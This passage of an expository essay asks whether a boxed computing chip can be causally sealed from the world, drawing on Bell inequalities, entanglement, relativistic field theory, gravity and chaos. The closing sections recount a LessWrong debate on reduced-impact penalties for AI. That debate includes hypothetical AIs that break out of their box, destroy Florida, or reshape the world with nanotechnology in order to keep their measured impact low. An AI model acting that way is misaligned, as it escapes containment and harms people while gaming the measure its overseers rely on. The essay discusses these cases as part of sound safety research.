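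$$a_0(b_0 + b_1) + a_1(b_0 - b_1) = \pm 2,$$

because one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is $2$ or $-2$. The average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived this limit, known as the CHSH bound. It also applies if the instructions give only probabilities.

Quantum theory predicts a higher number. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, describe the standard arrangement, in which the measurement directions in one laboratory lie halfway between those in the other. For three of the four combinations of measurements, the results agree with probability 0.854, and for the remaining one they disagree with that probability. Each combination contributes $2 \times 0.854 - 1$, or about 0.707, and the total is

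$$4 \times 0.707 = 2.83.$$

Experiments have confirmed that measurements on entangled particles can give a CHSH correlation value above 2. No set of instructions from the source can explain this. One possible explanation is that the measurement in one laboratory affects the result in the other.

David Bohm's 1952 theory has such an influence. Particles always have definite positions, and the velocity of each one depends on where the particles entangled with it are at that moment, however far away. A different measurement on one particle can therefore change the path of another. Nobody can use this to send a signal, because the exact positions are unknown and follow the probabilities of quantum theory, so they hide the influence as the random key hides the message in a one-time pad.

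On this view, the proof that B's reduced state never changes is correct, but it covers only the statistics of results at B. An individual result there can still depend on what someone did at A. Switching the chip at noon might immediately alter the path of an entangled air molecule across the room. No thickness of steel would prevent this, and no one would ever see it in the statistics.

### An influence that always hides

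Wood and Spekkens object that such an explanation needs *fine-tuning*. Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that independent variables will stay independent if the causal model's parameters change slightly. The one-time pad violates this assumption, because its output depends on the message if the key is even slightly biased. Wood and Spekkens prove that a classical causal model must also violate it to explain correlations above the CHSH bound without allowing signals. They borrow a comparison from Pearl, in which someone who sees a chair infers that there is one chair, not two with the first placed so that it exactly hides the second.

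Wood and Spekkens compare the arrangement above with one in which both experimenters choose between the same two incompatible directions. The second arrangement respects the bound, and shared instructions can explain it. Both arrangements have the same pattern of independence: the choices are independent of each other, and each result is independent of the choice made in the other laboratory. They differ in how strong their correlations are, so an algorithm that uses only independence cannot distinguish them.

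Fine-tuning makes Bohm's theory suspect but does not refute it. The perfect secrecy of a one-time pad is no coincidence, because cryptographers choose fair keys on purpose. Defenders of the theory argue that the hiding is no coincidence either, because particles settle into the quantum probabilities much as a gas settles into an even temperature. But their explanation implies that faster-than-light signals would be possible wherever particles had not yet settled, and nobody has observed such signals.

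Ormrod and Barrett propose a different solution. They still define influence as dependence through unitary evolution, and they allow the common cause to be a quantum system instead of a set of instructions. The source then influences both results, each experimenter's choice influences only the result in the same laboratory, and the model requires no fine-tuning. This weakens the idea of a common cause, because a quantum source, unlike the drop in air pressure that affects both the barometer and the storm, doesn't make the two results independent once we take it into account. In their interpretation, events also happen only relative to a chosen set of systems, so there may be no single fact about what an experimenter saw.

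Someone who wants to know why this particular result occurred may not find that satisfying. The disagreement is about what an explanation has to provide, and no measurement outside the box could settle it, because both sides predict the same statistics. The reduced state is the more useful standard for deciding whether a box is sealed, because an influence that never makes a difference to that state could not carry a message or change the probability of any outcome outside the box.

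### Free choice of settings

Bell's argument also assumes that the experimenters' choices are independent of the instructions the particles carry. Without this assumption, the bound no longer holds. Suppose the two upcoming choices are built into the source. It can then always make the results agree for three of the combinations of choices and disagree for the fourth. The total is 4, which is more than quantum theory allows.

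*Superdeterminism* is the view that something in the past fixes both the choices and the instructions, and that the correlation between them produces the results. It requires no influence between the laboratories. It assumes more than ordinary determinism, because the choices could have causes that go back to the early universe but have nothing to do with the particles, as with Bell's device that reads the millionth digit. Wood and Spekkens show that superdeterminism also needs fine-tuning, as does the proposal that the choices affect the source backwards in time, provided that proposal involves no causal loops.

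The assumption of free choice is Woodward's fourth condition, that an intervention must be independent of the effect's other causes. Randomized medical trials rely on it too. If hidden links between choices and results could be everywhere, we could never distinguish influence from correlation by experiment, whether for entangled particles or for a box with a radio transmitter.

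## Whether any region can be sealed

The definitions of influence by intervention, by possible histories and by quantum states all compare what happens outside a boundary under different choices inside it. A simpler idea, which needs no comparison, is that a box is sealed if nothing physical crosses its walls.

### Exchange across the wall

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe based a theory of causation on physical exchange. In Dowe's *Physical Causation* (2000), a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. Two objects interact causally when their paths meet and they exchange some of that quantity, as colliding billiard balls exchange momentum. On this theory, a system is sealed when no conserved quantity crosses its boundary, and we can define this without choosing a baseline or imagining an intervention.

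The conserved quantity theory of causation usually defines a conserved quantity as one whose total stays constant in a closed system. Christopher Hitchcock objected in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) that this is circular, because a closed system is just one that has no causal interactions with anything else. Sungho Choi tried to avoid the circularity in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems* (2003) by defining closure in terms of totals, without mentioning causes. Roughly, a system is open with respect to energy if the energy inside changes while the energy outside changes by the opposite amount, and otherwise it is closed.

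A definition of "closed" that considers only net changes may be good enough for defining conserved quantities. But under that definition, a box that absorbs exactly as much energy as it emits would count as closed, however much energy passes through its walls in both directions.

For a warm steel box, that traffic is large. Suppose that the computer uses 1 watt, and that the steel radiates this heat away at a temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C). A photon of thermal radiation has an average energy of about $2.70\,kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature, so the number of photons per second is

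$$\frac{1\ \text{J/s}}{2.70 \times (1.38 \times 10^{-23}\ \text{J/K}) \times 300\ \text{K}} \approx 9 \times 10^{19}.$$

The computer's 1 watt is a small part of the heat the box radiates. A black box one metre on each side emits about 2,760 watts at 300 kelvin and absorbs nearly as much from the room. If we ignore cooling by the air, the computer's 1 watt keeps the steel about 0.03 degrees warmer than the room.

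The box exchanges a lot of energy with the room, and would do so even with the computer switched off. Sorting and factoring drain the battery equally, so the total exchange is the same for both. To see whether the choice between them matters, we have to compare the patterns of radiation they would produce, which is the comparison the theory was supposed to avoid.

An engineer can reduce the computation's effect on what a steel enclosure radiates without reducing the radiation itself. Suppose the chip inside produces 3,600 joules of heat in an hour, enough to melt about 11 grams of ice. If she surrounds it with melting ice and insulation, the steel hardly warms, but it still radiates as any object does at that temperature. Some radiation is unavoidable because nothing can be cooled to absolute zero, but how much of it depends on the computation is determined by the engineering.

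Influence can also occur without any net exchange of energy. For example, two qubits can interact through a gate that reverses the sign of their joint state only when both are 1. Even if the states 0 and 1 have different energies, no energy passes between the qubits, because the gate never changes a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Yet each qubit can influence the other through phase kickback, as the target of a CNOT gate influences the control. A wall that blocks every transfer of energy could therefore still let influence through.

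### Breaking entanglement by measurement

Even a perfectly insulated box could be entangled with its surroundings. In his 1948 essay defending the need for nearly closed systems, Einstein described local action as the principle that "an external influence on A has no immediate effect on B". He also thought physics needs distant things to exist independently of one another. Clifton and Halvorson think entanglement worried him because it correlates the results of distant measurements. He presumably knew that it does not let a measurement in one place change the statistics in another.

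In ordinary quantum mechanics, an experimenter can deal with this worry. Suppose that Alice holds one particle of the pair $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$. She measures whether it is 0 or 1 and ignores the result. The pair is then in the state

$$\tfrac12\,|00\rangle\langle 00| + \tfrac12\,|11\rangle\langle 11|,$$

which is the state of a pair prepared by a secret coin toss. The results still match, but the entanglement is gone.

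Clifton and Halvorson show that Alice can end her system's entanglement, for any joint state and systems of any size, with a measurement that has a different result for each of a complete set of states. Each result leaves her system in one definite state, and a system in a definite state cannot be entangled with anything. However, the measurement may change the system she wanted to isolate.

### Why a sharp boundary fails

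Relativity makes this remedy harder to apply, because the contents of a region can't be defined exactly as the particles inside it. *Localization and Entanglement in Relativistic Quantum Physics* (Yngvason, 2014) gives a short proof that no consistent set of yes-or-no measurements of a particle's position can satisfy relativity's requirements exactly. Physicists therefore describe a region by its fields, such as the electromagnetic field, and by the von Neumann algebra of everything one could measure or do there.

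A theorem that Helmut Reeh and Siegfried Schlieder proved in 1961 implies that operators belonging to a single such region, however small, can turn the vacuum, the state of lowest energy, into a state as close as one likes to any state of the field anywhere. This seems to mean that Alice could rearrange a distant galaxy from inside the steel box.

Clifton and Halvorson explain why Alice cannot. Many of these operators represent a measurement followed by a selection of results. Suppose Alice measures her half of many singlet pairs and keeps only the pairs in which she found 0. The partner in every remaining pair will give 1, but she has not changed any of the partners. The theorem depends on the same kind of selection, together with correlations that the vacuum already contains.

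Because of these correlations, separate regions are normally entangled. Every unentangled state of two bounded regions has entangled states arbitrarily close to it, so Alice would need impossibly precise knowledge of the state to be certain that she had removed all the entanglement. Clifton and Halvorson regard this as a practical limit. It is not special to relativity, since it also applies to the positions of two ordinary particles.

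A stricter limit comes from the algebra of a sharply bounded region. In all the models that physicists have worked out, this algebra is *type III*, in which no measurement result picks out one definite state. However detailed the result, as much remains undetermined in the region as before. Alice's remedy relied on results that leave nothing undetermined, so it is unavailable in these models.

Clifton and Halvorson turn this into a proof by contradiction. The proof applies to two regions with a gap between them and to a dense set of their states, meaning a set with members arbitrarily close to every state of the two regions.

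1. Suppose that Alice applies an operation $K$ in her region and thereby breaks the entanglement with Bob's region.
2. Nothing that Bob does in his own region can restore the entanglement. By a result of the Reeh–Schlieder kind, however, his operations can bring the field arbitrarily close to any state that $K$ could have produced.
3. Therefore every state that $K$ can produce is unentangled.
4. But because no operation in Alice's region leaves it in a single definite state, those states still allow incompatible measurements in both regions. Some of them must be entangled, which contradicts step 3.

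The proof covers standard measurements and single operations such as $K$, but not every mixture of operations. Clifton and Halvorson doubt that such a mixture should count as a success if none of the operations in it breaks the entanglement.

The situation is worse if there is no gap, because for many regions every possible state of the field is then entangled between the region and everything outside its reach. It makes no sense to ask how strongly, since any reasonable scale would give all these states the same value. *How is quantum information localized in gravity?* (Donnelly and Giddings, 2017) gives the physical reason. Neighbouring parts of a field are entangled at every distance, however small, and breaking all this entanglement along a surface would take infinite energy.

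At least within these theories, the chip cannot be made fully independent of its surroundings, even in principle. But the entanglement between them carries no signal, so the chip cannot influence anything outside through it, and no one outside can use it to learn what the chip computes.

### A detector that clicks in the dark

Correlations in the vacuum can look like influence. Enrico Fermi imagined two atoms a distance $r$ apart, one of them excited. The excited atom emits a photon, which excites the other atom. The second atom should not respond before the time $r/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. But some physicists calculated that its probability of being excited rises above zero immediately, which suggested an influence faster than light.

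According to Yngvason, the mistake lies in assuming that a detector can have exactly zero chance of responding when nothing has arrived. No detector confined to a bounded region has this property, because even in the vacuum it has some chance of clicking. The better procedure is to compare two states of the field, $\varphi$ with the first atom excited and $\omega$ without the excitation:

$$D_O(\varphi, \omega) = \sup\big\{\,|\varphi(A) - \omega(A)| \;:\; A \in \mathcal{A}(O),\ \|A\| \le 1\,\big\}.$$

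Here $\varphi(A)$ is the average result of measuring $A$ in the state $\varphi$, and the formula gives the largest difference between the two states' averages for any measurement in the region $O$. For ordinary quantum systems, this is twice the trace distance. Yngvason reports that the difference does not spread faster than light, although a single detector click does not prove that the states differ.

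An engineer testing the steel box has the same problem. A reading on her instrument is evidence of a leak only if a different computation inside the box would have made that reading less likely.

### Leaving a gap

Alice can break the entanglement if she may work in a slightly larger region than the one she wants to isolate. Most well-behaved field theories have the *split property*, which means that if one region lies inside another with a gap between their edges, an ordinary quantum system fits in between. This system includes everything measurable in the inner region and lies entirely within the outer one. It does have measurements that leave it in one definite state, so Alice can use a version of the old remedy.

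Yngvason gives the result in a strong form. For any state $\varphi$ that Alice wants in the inner region, there is an operation within the outer region that turns every initial state $\omega$ into a new state $\omega_W$ with

$$\omega_W(AB) = \varphi(A)\,\omega(B)$$

for every $A$ measured in the inner region and every $B$ measured beyond the outer one. The inner region is then in the state she chose, the world beyond the gap is as it was, and the two are completely uncorrelated. She does not need to know the initial state, and she does not have to discard any failed attempts. She can even make both sides look exactly like the vacuum while removing the correlations between them. Yngvason calls the gap a "security margin".

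Escolà Farràs and Braun's definition of influence requires the experimenter's system to start out uncorrelated with everything else, but leaves open whether this is possible. In a theory with the split property, the system can in principle start out exactly uncorrelated if she leaves a gap around it. The lack of correlation lasts only for a moment, though. The split property concerns regions that light has no time to travel between, so it does not stop the chip from warming the steel a second later.

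Summers (2009), in *Subsystems and Independence in Relativistic Microscopic Physics*, compares several degrees of independence between regions:

| Degree of independence | What it allows | Regions that touch | Regions with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible measurements | Anyone can measure both regions without interference | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical independence | Each region can be in any state, whatever the state of the other | Usually | Usually |
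| Operational independence | Any pair of operations on the two regions can be combined into one that acts on each separately | No | Usually |
| Split property | An ordinary quantum system can separate the regions | No | Usually |

The table covers regions that light has no time to travel between. "Usually" means in typical models. Some theories need a minimum gap between the regions, and in a few no gap is large enough. The known theories where no gap is enough are physically odd, such as those in which the number of kinds of particle grows very rapidly with mass. Certain infinite wedge-shaped regions also cannot be split however far apart they are, but this doesn't apply to a steel box, which is finite.

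The split property also follows from a condition that limits how densely energy levels can be packed in a bounded region. Physicists have good reason to expect real matter to satisfy this condition, but they have not proved the split property for the theories that describe the real world. When Yngvason wrote, rigorous constructions of theories with interacting particles existed only for one or two dimensions of space.

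Salmon and Dowe's theory also needs a gap around a region's edge, because without one we can't say how much energy the region contains, and so whether any has left. Summers notes that no one can measure the total energy of a field inside a bounded region. With the split property, however, a quantity in a slightly larger region can replace it for every experiment in the smaller one.

In practice, the gap can be tiny. Yngvason reports that if a theory's lightest particle has mass, correlations in the vacuum fall off exponentially beyond that particle's Compton wavelength. For a particle as heavy as the electron, this distance is about $2.4 \times 10^{-12}$ metres, a few per cent of the width of an atom. Photons have no mass, so correlations in the electromagnetic field fade more slowly.

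Real instruments also blur fine detail. Ibnouhsein (2014) argues in *Corrélations quantiques et structures causales* that an instrument with limited spatial resolution in effect leaves the highest energies out of the system it measures. What remains behaves like an ordinary localised system with finite entanglement. The infinite entanglement at a sharp edge is therefore not an obstacle for an engineer, because her description of the box never has a perfectly sharp edge.

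### What the outside field reveals

Gravity prevents anything with mass from being perfectly sealed. A metal case can hide an electric charge because positive and negative charges can cancel, but mass has no negative counterpart, so everything inside the case adds to its pull on the outside world. For a single electron, this pull is negligible in practice. It accelerates an object one metre away at about $6 \times 10^{-41}$ metres per second squared. If this acceleration had acted since the Big Bang, the object would now be moving at less than $10^{-22}$ metres per second.

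Gravity makes it hard to define a local system in quantum theory. Donnelly and Giddings explain that an operator that creates a particle must also create the particle's gravitational field, which extends to infinity. Operators in distant regions therefore do not commute exactly, so the separate algebras used in field theory are not available. They ask whether a weaker kind of separation is still possible, in which a region can be in different states that no outside measurement could tell apart.

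Similar rules apply in electricity. An electron's field lines run out to infinity. If a region contains several charges, we can imagine bending all their field lines so that they meet at one point inside it. A single standard field then runs from that point to the outside. The law that relates charge to the electric field at a given moment permits this because it fixes only the total number of lines that leave the region. The outside field can therefore be the same for every arrangement of charges with the same total charge.

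When a charge moves inside a real box without electrical shielding, the field outside usually changes a little later. But Donnelly and Giddings showed that the laws of physics do not require the field outside to carry any information about the charges inside beyond their total. If it does carry more, that is an ordinary leak, which better shielding might stop.

For weak gravity without quantum effects, they reach a similar conclusion. The field outside does not have to reveal anything about the region except its *Poincaré charges*, ten numbers that give its energy, momentum, angular momentum and the motion of its centre of mass. If sorting and factoring use the same energy and leave the other charges unchanged, the field outside could in principle be the same for both, and weighing the box would then not show which computation it had done.

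The quantum case is less settled. Donnelly and Giddings argue that information can still be local in weak quantum gravity if there is a suitable symmetry. For example, if two kinds of particle differed in some property but gravitated identically, the gravitational field outside the box would be the same whichever kind was inside. Their sequel, *Gravitational splitting at first order* (2018), extends the construction to quantum fields in general, but only to the lowest order in the strength of gravity. They expect the full theory to modify this picture.

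### Can the far field reveal everything?

Other physicists think that full quantum gravity allows no local secrets at all. Alok Laddha, Suvrat Raju and colleagues argue in *The Holographic Nature of Null Infinity* (2020) that measurements far away contain complete information about what lies inside. The core of the argument is short. In a theory of gravity, the total energy of the world shows up in the gravitational field at great distances. An observer out there could therefore in principle measure $P_0$, which asks whether the world is in its vacuum state $|0\rangle$. By a theorem like Reeh and Schlieder's, operators $X_n$ that belong to the distant region can turn the vacuum into any other state $|n\rangle$, to any desired accuracy. It follows that

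$$|n\rangle\langle m| = X_n\,P_0\,X_m^\dagger.$$

Every quantity in the world is a sum of terms like the one on the left, and everything on the right belongs to the distant region. The distant observer could therefore measure any quantity, including what the chip is computing.

The argument fails without gravity, because measuring the total energy then requires access to the whole world, including the inside of the box. Even with gravity, nobody could carry out the measurement, because they would have to distinguish the exact vacuum from every other state and then combine the result with equally delicate operations on the distant field.

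*Holography and localization of information in quantum gravity*, a 2023 reply by Eyoab Bahiru, Alexandre Belin, Kyriakos Papadodimas and colleagues, argues that information can be localized in model universes where a theory on the boundary describes all the gravity inside. The distant field matters so much in the other argument partly because a position in empty space has to be specified relative to something far away. If the universe contains enough structure, positions can be specified relative to that instead. A quantity defined this way, such as a field a certain distance from a particular star, can be undetectable from the gravitational charges at the boundary at every order of approximation in weak gravity.

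The two sides need not contradict each other. An effect can be too small to appear at any order of such an approximation without being zero, just as $e^{-1/x}$ is smaller than any given power of $x$ when $x$ is positive and small enough. The reply does not rule out that the distant field reveals the chip's state through effects of this size. Whether it does depends on the full theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. Any such leak from the steel box would be far weaker than the heat.

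### Where the parts come from

All these results assume a division of the world into an inside and an outside. Quantum theory allows the same set of states to be divided in many ways, and the division affects what counts as entangled.

Two particles have four basic joint states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can describe the pair by whether the particles agree or disagree and whether the superposition has a plus or a minus sign, instead of by the value of each particle. The entangled state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$ then becomes "agree, plus", with a definite value for each property and no entanglement between them. Conversely, if the first particle is in the state $|+\rangle$ and the second is 0, the particles are not entangled, but the two new properties are maximally entangled.

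Paolo Zanardi examined such alternative divisions in *Virtual Quantum Subsystems* (2001), and he and his colleagues later argued that the operations and measurements available to us determine which division is relevant. Someone who can handle each particle separately has good reason to treat the particles as the parts, while agreement and sign are the natural parts for someone whose instruments act only on those two properties.

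If we may divide the world however we like, sealing becomes trivial. Let $U$ be the evolution of the world from noon to one o'clock. For every quantity $N$ outside the box at noon, define a new quantity at one o'clock:

$$N' = U\,(I \otimes N)\,U^\dagger.$$

Expressed in terms of the state at noon, $N'$ is $I \otimes N$, which commutes with everything in the chip. By the commutation test, the chip therefore has no influence on any of these quantities. If we call them "the outside", every box is sealed, even a cardboard one with a radio transmitter inside. But each $N'$ is a complicated mixture of air, steel and chip that no thermometer or radio receiver measures.

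In *Quantum Mereology* (2020), Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh look for a less arbitrary division, using only the space of possible states and the law of evolution. They search for one in which one part behaves almost classically. Its position should stay fairly well defined, and if it starts unentangled with the rest, it should become entangled only slowly. This rules out jumbles like $N'$, but the chip, the steel box and the whole building all still qualify, as they do under Ormrod's definition of a system. The engineer therefore has to say which of them she wants to seal.

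## Whether an unpredictable difference counts as an effect

Suppose the engineer draws her boundary at the surface of the steel, and only a little heat gets through it. The air in the room still moves slightly differently depending on whether the program sorts or factors. The program chooses sorting, and a year later a storm hits a coastal town that it would have missed if the program had chosen factoring. Nobody could have predicted or used this difference. Did the choice affect the town?

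### How small differences grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical states tend to move apart exponentially. If the difference between them starts at $d_0$, then as long as it stays small,

$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where the rate $\lambda$ depends on the system. The difference therefore reaches a size $L$ after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{L}{d_0}.$$

Because of the logarithm, a smaller initial difference takes only slightly longer to grow to $L$. If $d_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the difference reaches $L$ about $7/\lambda$ later.

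Park cites a 1978 calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. In it, two oxygen atoms that obey classical mechanics collide repeatedly in a closed container, while the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe pulls on them. By their 56th collision, this pull has noticeably changed where they collide.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. A pull that acted equally on both atoms would not change their motion relative to each other, so only the difference between the two pulls matters. Let the atoms be $l = 10^{-7}$ metres apart, which is roughly how far a molecule in air travels between collisions, and let this flight take $t = 2 \times 10^{-10}$ seconds. Put the electron, with mass $m$, at a distance of $R = 10^{26}$ metres, or about ten billion light years. During one flight, the electron shifts one atom relative to the other by about

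$$\frac{G\,m\,l\,t^2}{R^3} \approx 2 \times 10^{-145}\ \text{metres}.$$

To change where the atoms collide, this shift has to grow to about the width of an atom, which is $10^{135}$ times larger. Because atoms are round, a small shift in where they touch slightly changes the direction they leave in, and the shift grows over the long flight to the next collision. Each collision multiplies it by perhaps 200 to 400, so the growth takes 52 to 59 collisions. In ordinary air, that many collisions take about a hundred-millionth of a second. Moving the electron ten times further away would add only one or two collisions.

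Chaos develops more slowly and less regularly in the atmosphere. Park gives its timescale as about 14 days for the weather, compared with about 5 seconds for a double pendulum. He also notes that small errors in weather models multiply quickly at first, but how far they spread to large scales varies a great deal. Nobody can say when the warmth of the steel would affect a storm, though a year seems long enough.

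### The same odds either way

Exact states move apart under chaos, but probabilities converge. Park describes this with a drop of ink in a glass of water. Wherever the drop lands, the ink ends up spread through the whole glass. If we start with a whole range of possible states instead of one exact state, a chaotic system stretches that range into thin filaments that spread through all the states available to it. This property is called *mixing*. For any two large-scale events $A$ and $B$,

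$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P(B \text{ at time } t \mid A \text{ at time } 0) = P(B).$$

So after long enough, a butterfly's wingbeat makes no difference to the probability of a tornado, even for someone who knows the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere. "The butterfly flaps" covers many slightly different flaps, some of which lead to a tornado. The same proportion of the ways it could sit still also lead to one. Park points out that Edward Lorenz, who made the butterfly famous, similarly said that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

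Suppose that on any given day a tornado has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a particular farm. A butterfly flaps its wings, and a month later a tornado hits the farm. If the butterfly had sat still, the weather would in effect have been drawn again at random, and there is a 99.999 per cent chance that no tornado would have hit the farm that day. By the usual standards for counterfactuals, then, the tornado would not have hit if the butterfly had not flapped. Yet the probability of a tornado hitting the farm that day was one in 100,000 whether or not the butterfly flapped.

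The tornado depends on the flap even though the two do not correlate. This is the reverse of the barometer case, where the barometer correlates with a storm that does not depend on it. Park contrasts the flap with the sneeze of a man in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. That tornado would come whether or not he sneezed, and however he sneezed. Neither the flap nor the sneeze changes the probability of a tornado, but the tornado is extremely sensitive to the flap and insensitive to the sneeze, a difference that statistics on sneezes, flaps and tornadoes would not reveal.

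### An argument on LessWrong

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong posted *The mathematics of reduced impact* on LessWrong, an online forum, and asked for help with a definition. He wanted to penalise an AI for the size of its effect on the world. A random event $X$ would determine whether the AI's program goes out into the world ($X=1$) or disappears ($X=0$). For each group $W$ of similar possible worlds, the designers would compare its probability in the two cases and add up the differences

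$$|P(W \mid X=1) - P(W \mid X=0)|.$$

Armstrong specified that one must estimate the two probabilities separately before subtracting. If one estimated the size of the difference directly, chaotic effects could make the estimate large. For example, someone who suspected that the AI would move a hurricane would expect a large difference, even with no idea where the hurricane would go.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep the world on the course it would have taken without the AI. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but did not share this objection. He suggested counting only what happens outside a well-insulated box during the next hour, and sterilising the box before anyone looks inside. Yudkowsky replied that butterfly effects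 would escape from a sterilised box too. He said that even a different pattern of transistor firings in the past "will still radiate out to larger and larger effects".

Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. The probability that the AI gives to any particular claim about the future, such as that a storm will hit a certain town, will generally be about the same whichever way the electrons in the chip move. He thought this was true of physical chances as well, and that what he does now makes no significant difference to the odds of a coin toss tomorrow, even if he is omniscient. He proposed measuring the trace distance between the states of the world outside, averaging over the inside of the box, but said he was not very confident about this part.

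Yudkowsky replied with a case in which someone asks an AI whether a certain program will ever halt. The AI answers "yes", and seeing the word makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To keep its impact low, the AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself. Yudkowsky could not see how trace distance would stop this.

The commenter wedrifid agreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that the universe is in one particular state, from which the laws of physics could lead to a hurricane without the sneeze and to none with it. On this view, the hurricane's "background probability" describes only our ignorance. Wedrifid added that quantum theory does not change the principle, because the sneeze would still make a significant difference to how much of the future contains a hurricane.

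### A storm made of bits

Christiano offered a simple model in which the hurricane is the XOR of a million events. Each event is a bit, either 0 or 1, and the hurricane happens if an odd number of the bits are 1. Flipping any one bit therefore creates or prevents the hurricane.

Now suppose that bit $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Write $+1$ for a bit that is 0 and $-1$ for a bit that is 1. The average of this number is $1 - 2p_i$, and multiplying the numbers for all the bits gives $-1$ exactly when there is a hurricane. Since the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages,

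$$P(\text{hurricane}) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \prod_i (1 - 2p_i)\Big).$$

Let one of the bits be the program's choice, with 0 for factoring and 1 for sorting. Changing the choice reverses the sign of the product, so the probability of a hurricane shifts by

$$\prod_{\text{other bits}} |1 - 2p_i|.$$

The result for 1,000 other bits depends on how much someone knows about them:

| What someone knows about the other 1,000 bits | Shift in the probability |
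|---|---|
| All of them exactly | 1 |
| Each one, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error | 0.82 |
| Each one, with a 1 in 100 chance of error | 0.0000000017 |
| 999 of them exactly, while the last is a fair coin | 0 |

In every row, the hurricane would have turned out differently if the program had chosen differently. The fair coin hides this dependence, just as the random key hides the message in a one-time pad.

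Christiano said that learning about one event is informative only for someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid corrected him, saying that strictly one needs only some information about each of them. Wedrifid is right, since the product in the formula is zero only if some $p_i$ is exactly one half. But Christiano is right that a large shift requires nearly perfect information. To shift the probability by at least half, one needs an error rate below about $0.35/N$ for $N$ other bits, which is about one error in three million when there are a million bits.

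Real storms are not XORs, and many outcomes that depend on a large number of inputs do not behave like XORs. Consider an election in which 1,001 people vote by tossing fair coins. One vote matters only if the other 1,000 are tied, which has a probability of about 2.5 per cent. The vote then decides the election for the side it was cast for, so changing it shifts that side's probability of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. In the XOR, changing one bit always changes the outcome, but if another bit is a fair coin, the change is as likely to cause the hurricane as to prevent it. Christiano suggested that his argument needs only an outcome that is sufficiently sensitive to many different inputs. Long-range weather plausibly meets that condition, but an election does not.

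The model also assumes that the bits are independent. The program could steer the storm if its choice changed other bits too, or if it could read the coin before choosing.

### What chaos does to trace distance

Christiano's suggestion about trace distance needs more care than the XOR model. Suppose that someone destroys the box at one o'clock, after which the outside world evolves on its own by a unitary operator $U$. Let $\rho$ be the state of the outside if the program sorted, and $\sigma$ its state if the program factored. Then

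$$D(U\rho\,U^\dagger,\; U\sigma\,U^\dagger) = D(\rho,\sigma).$$

The trace distance stays the same because any measurement someone could make later corresponds to some measurement, perhaps an extremely difficult one, that they could make now. So chaos never increases the distance, however much the weather changes.

Berry's atoms show how this fits with exponential growth. For someone who knows their exact positions, the states with and without the electron's pull differ from the first flight on, and the trace distance is already 1. If someone knows the positions only to within a tenth of an atom's width, a shift of $2 \times 10^{-145}$ metres moves the whole range of possible positions by about one part in $10^{134}$, so the trace distance is about $10^{-134}$. After 56 collisions, the atoms are on visibly different paths, but the trace distance resulting from that first shift is still about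 $10^{-134}$, so this person has almost no better chance than before of guessing whether the electron was there.

But chaos does not reduce the trace distance for the whole outside world either. In an hour, the computer's heat makes the steel emit about $3 \times 10^{23}$ photons. If we treat them as independent, like tosses of a slightly biased coin, a difference of only $2 \times 10^{-12}$ per photon is enough to give a trace distance of about 0.7 between all the photons from sorting and all the photons from factoring. That per-photon difference corresponds, very roughly, to a temperature difference of less than a billionth of a degree at the surface. Unless the insulation is extraordinarily good, the complete state of the outside may therefore reveal which computation ran before the weather has had time to change.

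Chaos can hide this difference from anyone who looks only at large-scale variables. The information about the computation stays in the world but spreads among so many photons and molecules that no weather station could recover it. Averaging over the inside of the box is therefore not enough, and Christiano's argument also depends on the coarse-graining he had included in his proposal.

Quantum theory counts against wedrifid here, at least for ordinary weather. It doesn't give atoms exact positions, and the spread in their possible positions is vastly larger than the shifts in Berry's example. Chaos amplifies this spread as well as the shifts. After enough time, a storm should have nearly the same probability under either choice, even for someone who knows the exact quantum state of the atmosphere at noon. The choice may make a large difference to the odds in some special states, but we have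 no reason to expect the atmosphere to be in one.

In a deterministic classical universe, an omniscient observer would have no such uncertainty. Yudkowsky asked to discuss a classical universe in which probabilities exist only in the AI's beliefs, and Christiano accepted. Christiano's argument still works there for anyone with limited computing power, because of Yao's XOR lemma. Roughly, if no feasible computation can reliably predict any one of many independent bits, then none can predict their XOR much better than by guessing. So a hurricane can be unpredictable to someone who knows every relevant fact but cannot do the calculation.

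### A consequence that someone can foresee

Wedrifid then gave an example that does not rely on chaos. The program in the question halts only if a certain theorem is true, so the answer "yes" amounts to a proof. The proof improves understanding of some detail of physics, which leads to a new way of producing energy and then to large changes in society. The AI can foresee all this, and also that the researchers might learn even more if it refused to answer.

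Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid on the example. He had been thinking of a similar one, in which the AI foresees that its answer will lead a researcher to break up with their partner, and then does everything it can to reunite them. He thought a single foreseeable effect of this kind was enough to rule out the hope that the consequences would always be as unpredictable as the XOR.

The example refutes the claim that all distant effects disappear when we compare probability distributions. An AI that can predict a consequence assigns it different probabilities depending on the answer. But the example does not show that different transistor firings have large effects in the same sense, because the firings act through random motion in the air, not through people who read and understand the answer.

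Christiano replied that his version already excluded such cases, because nobody reads the answer until after the hour that the penalty covers. In the meantime, someone destroys everything in the box except the part that stores the answer. He conceded that the AI could choose the answer maliciously and that it could have a large effect later, and he was sceptical that anyone could prevent this. He also doubted that designers could define "the inside of the box" or "the next hour" for an AI. He defended only the narrower claim that the butterfly effects of shuffling electrons are not the problem.

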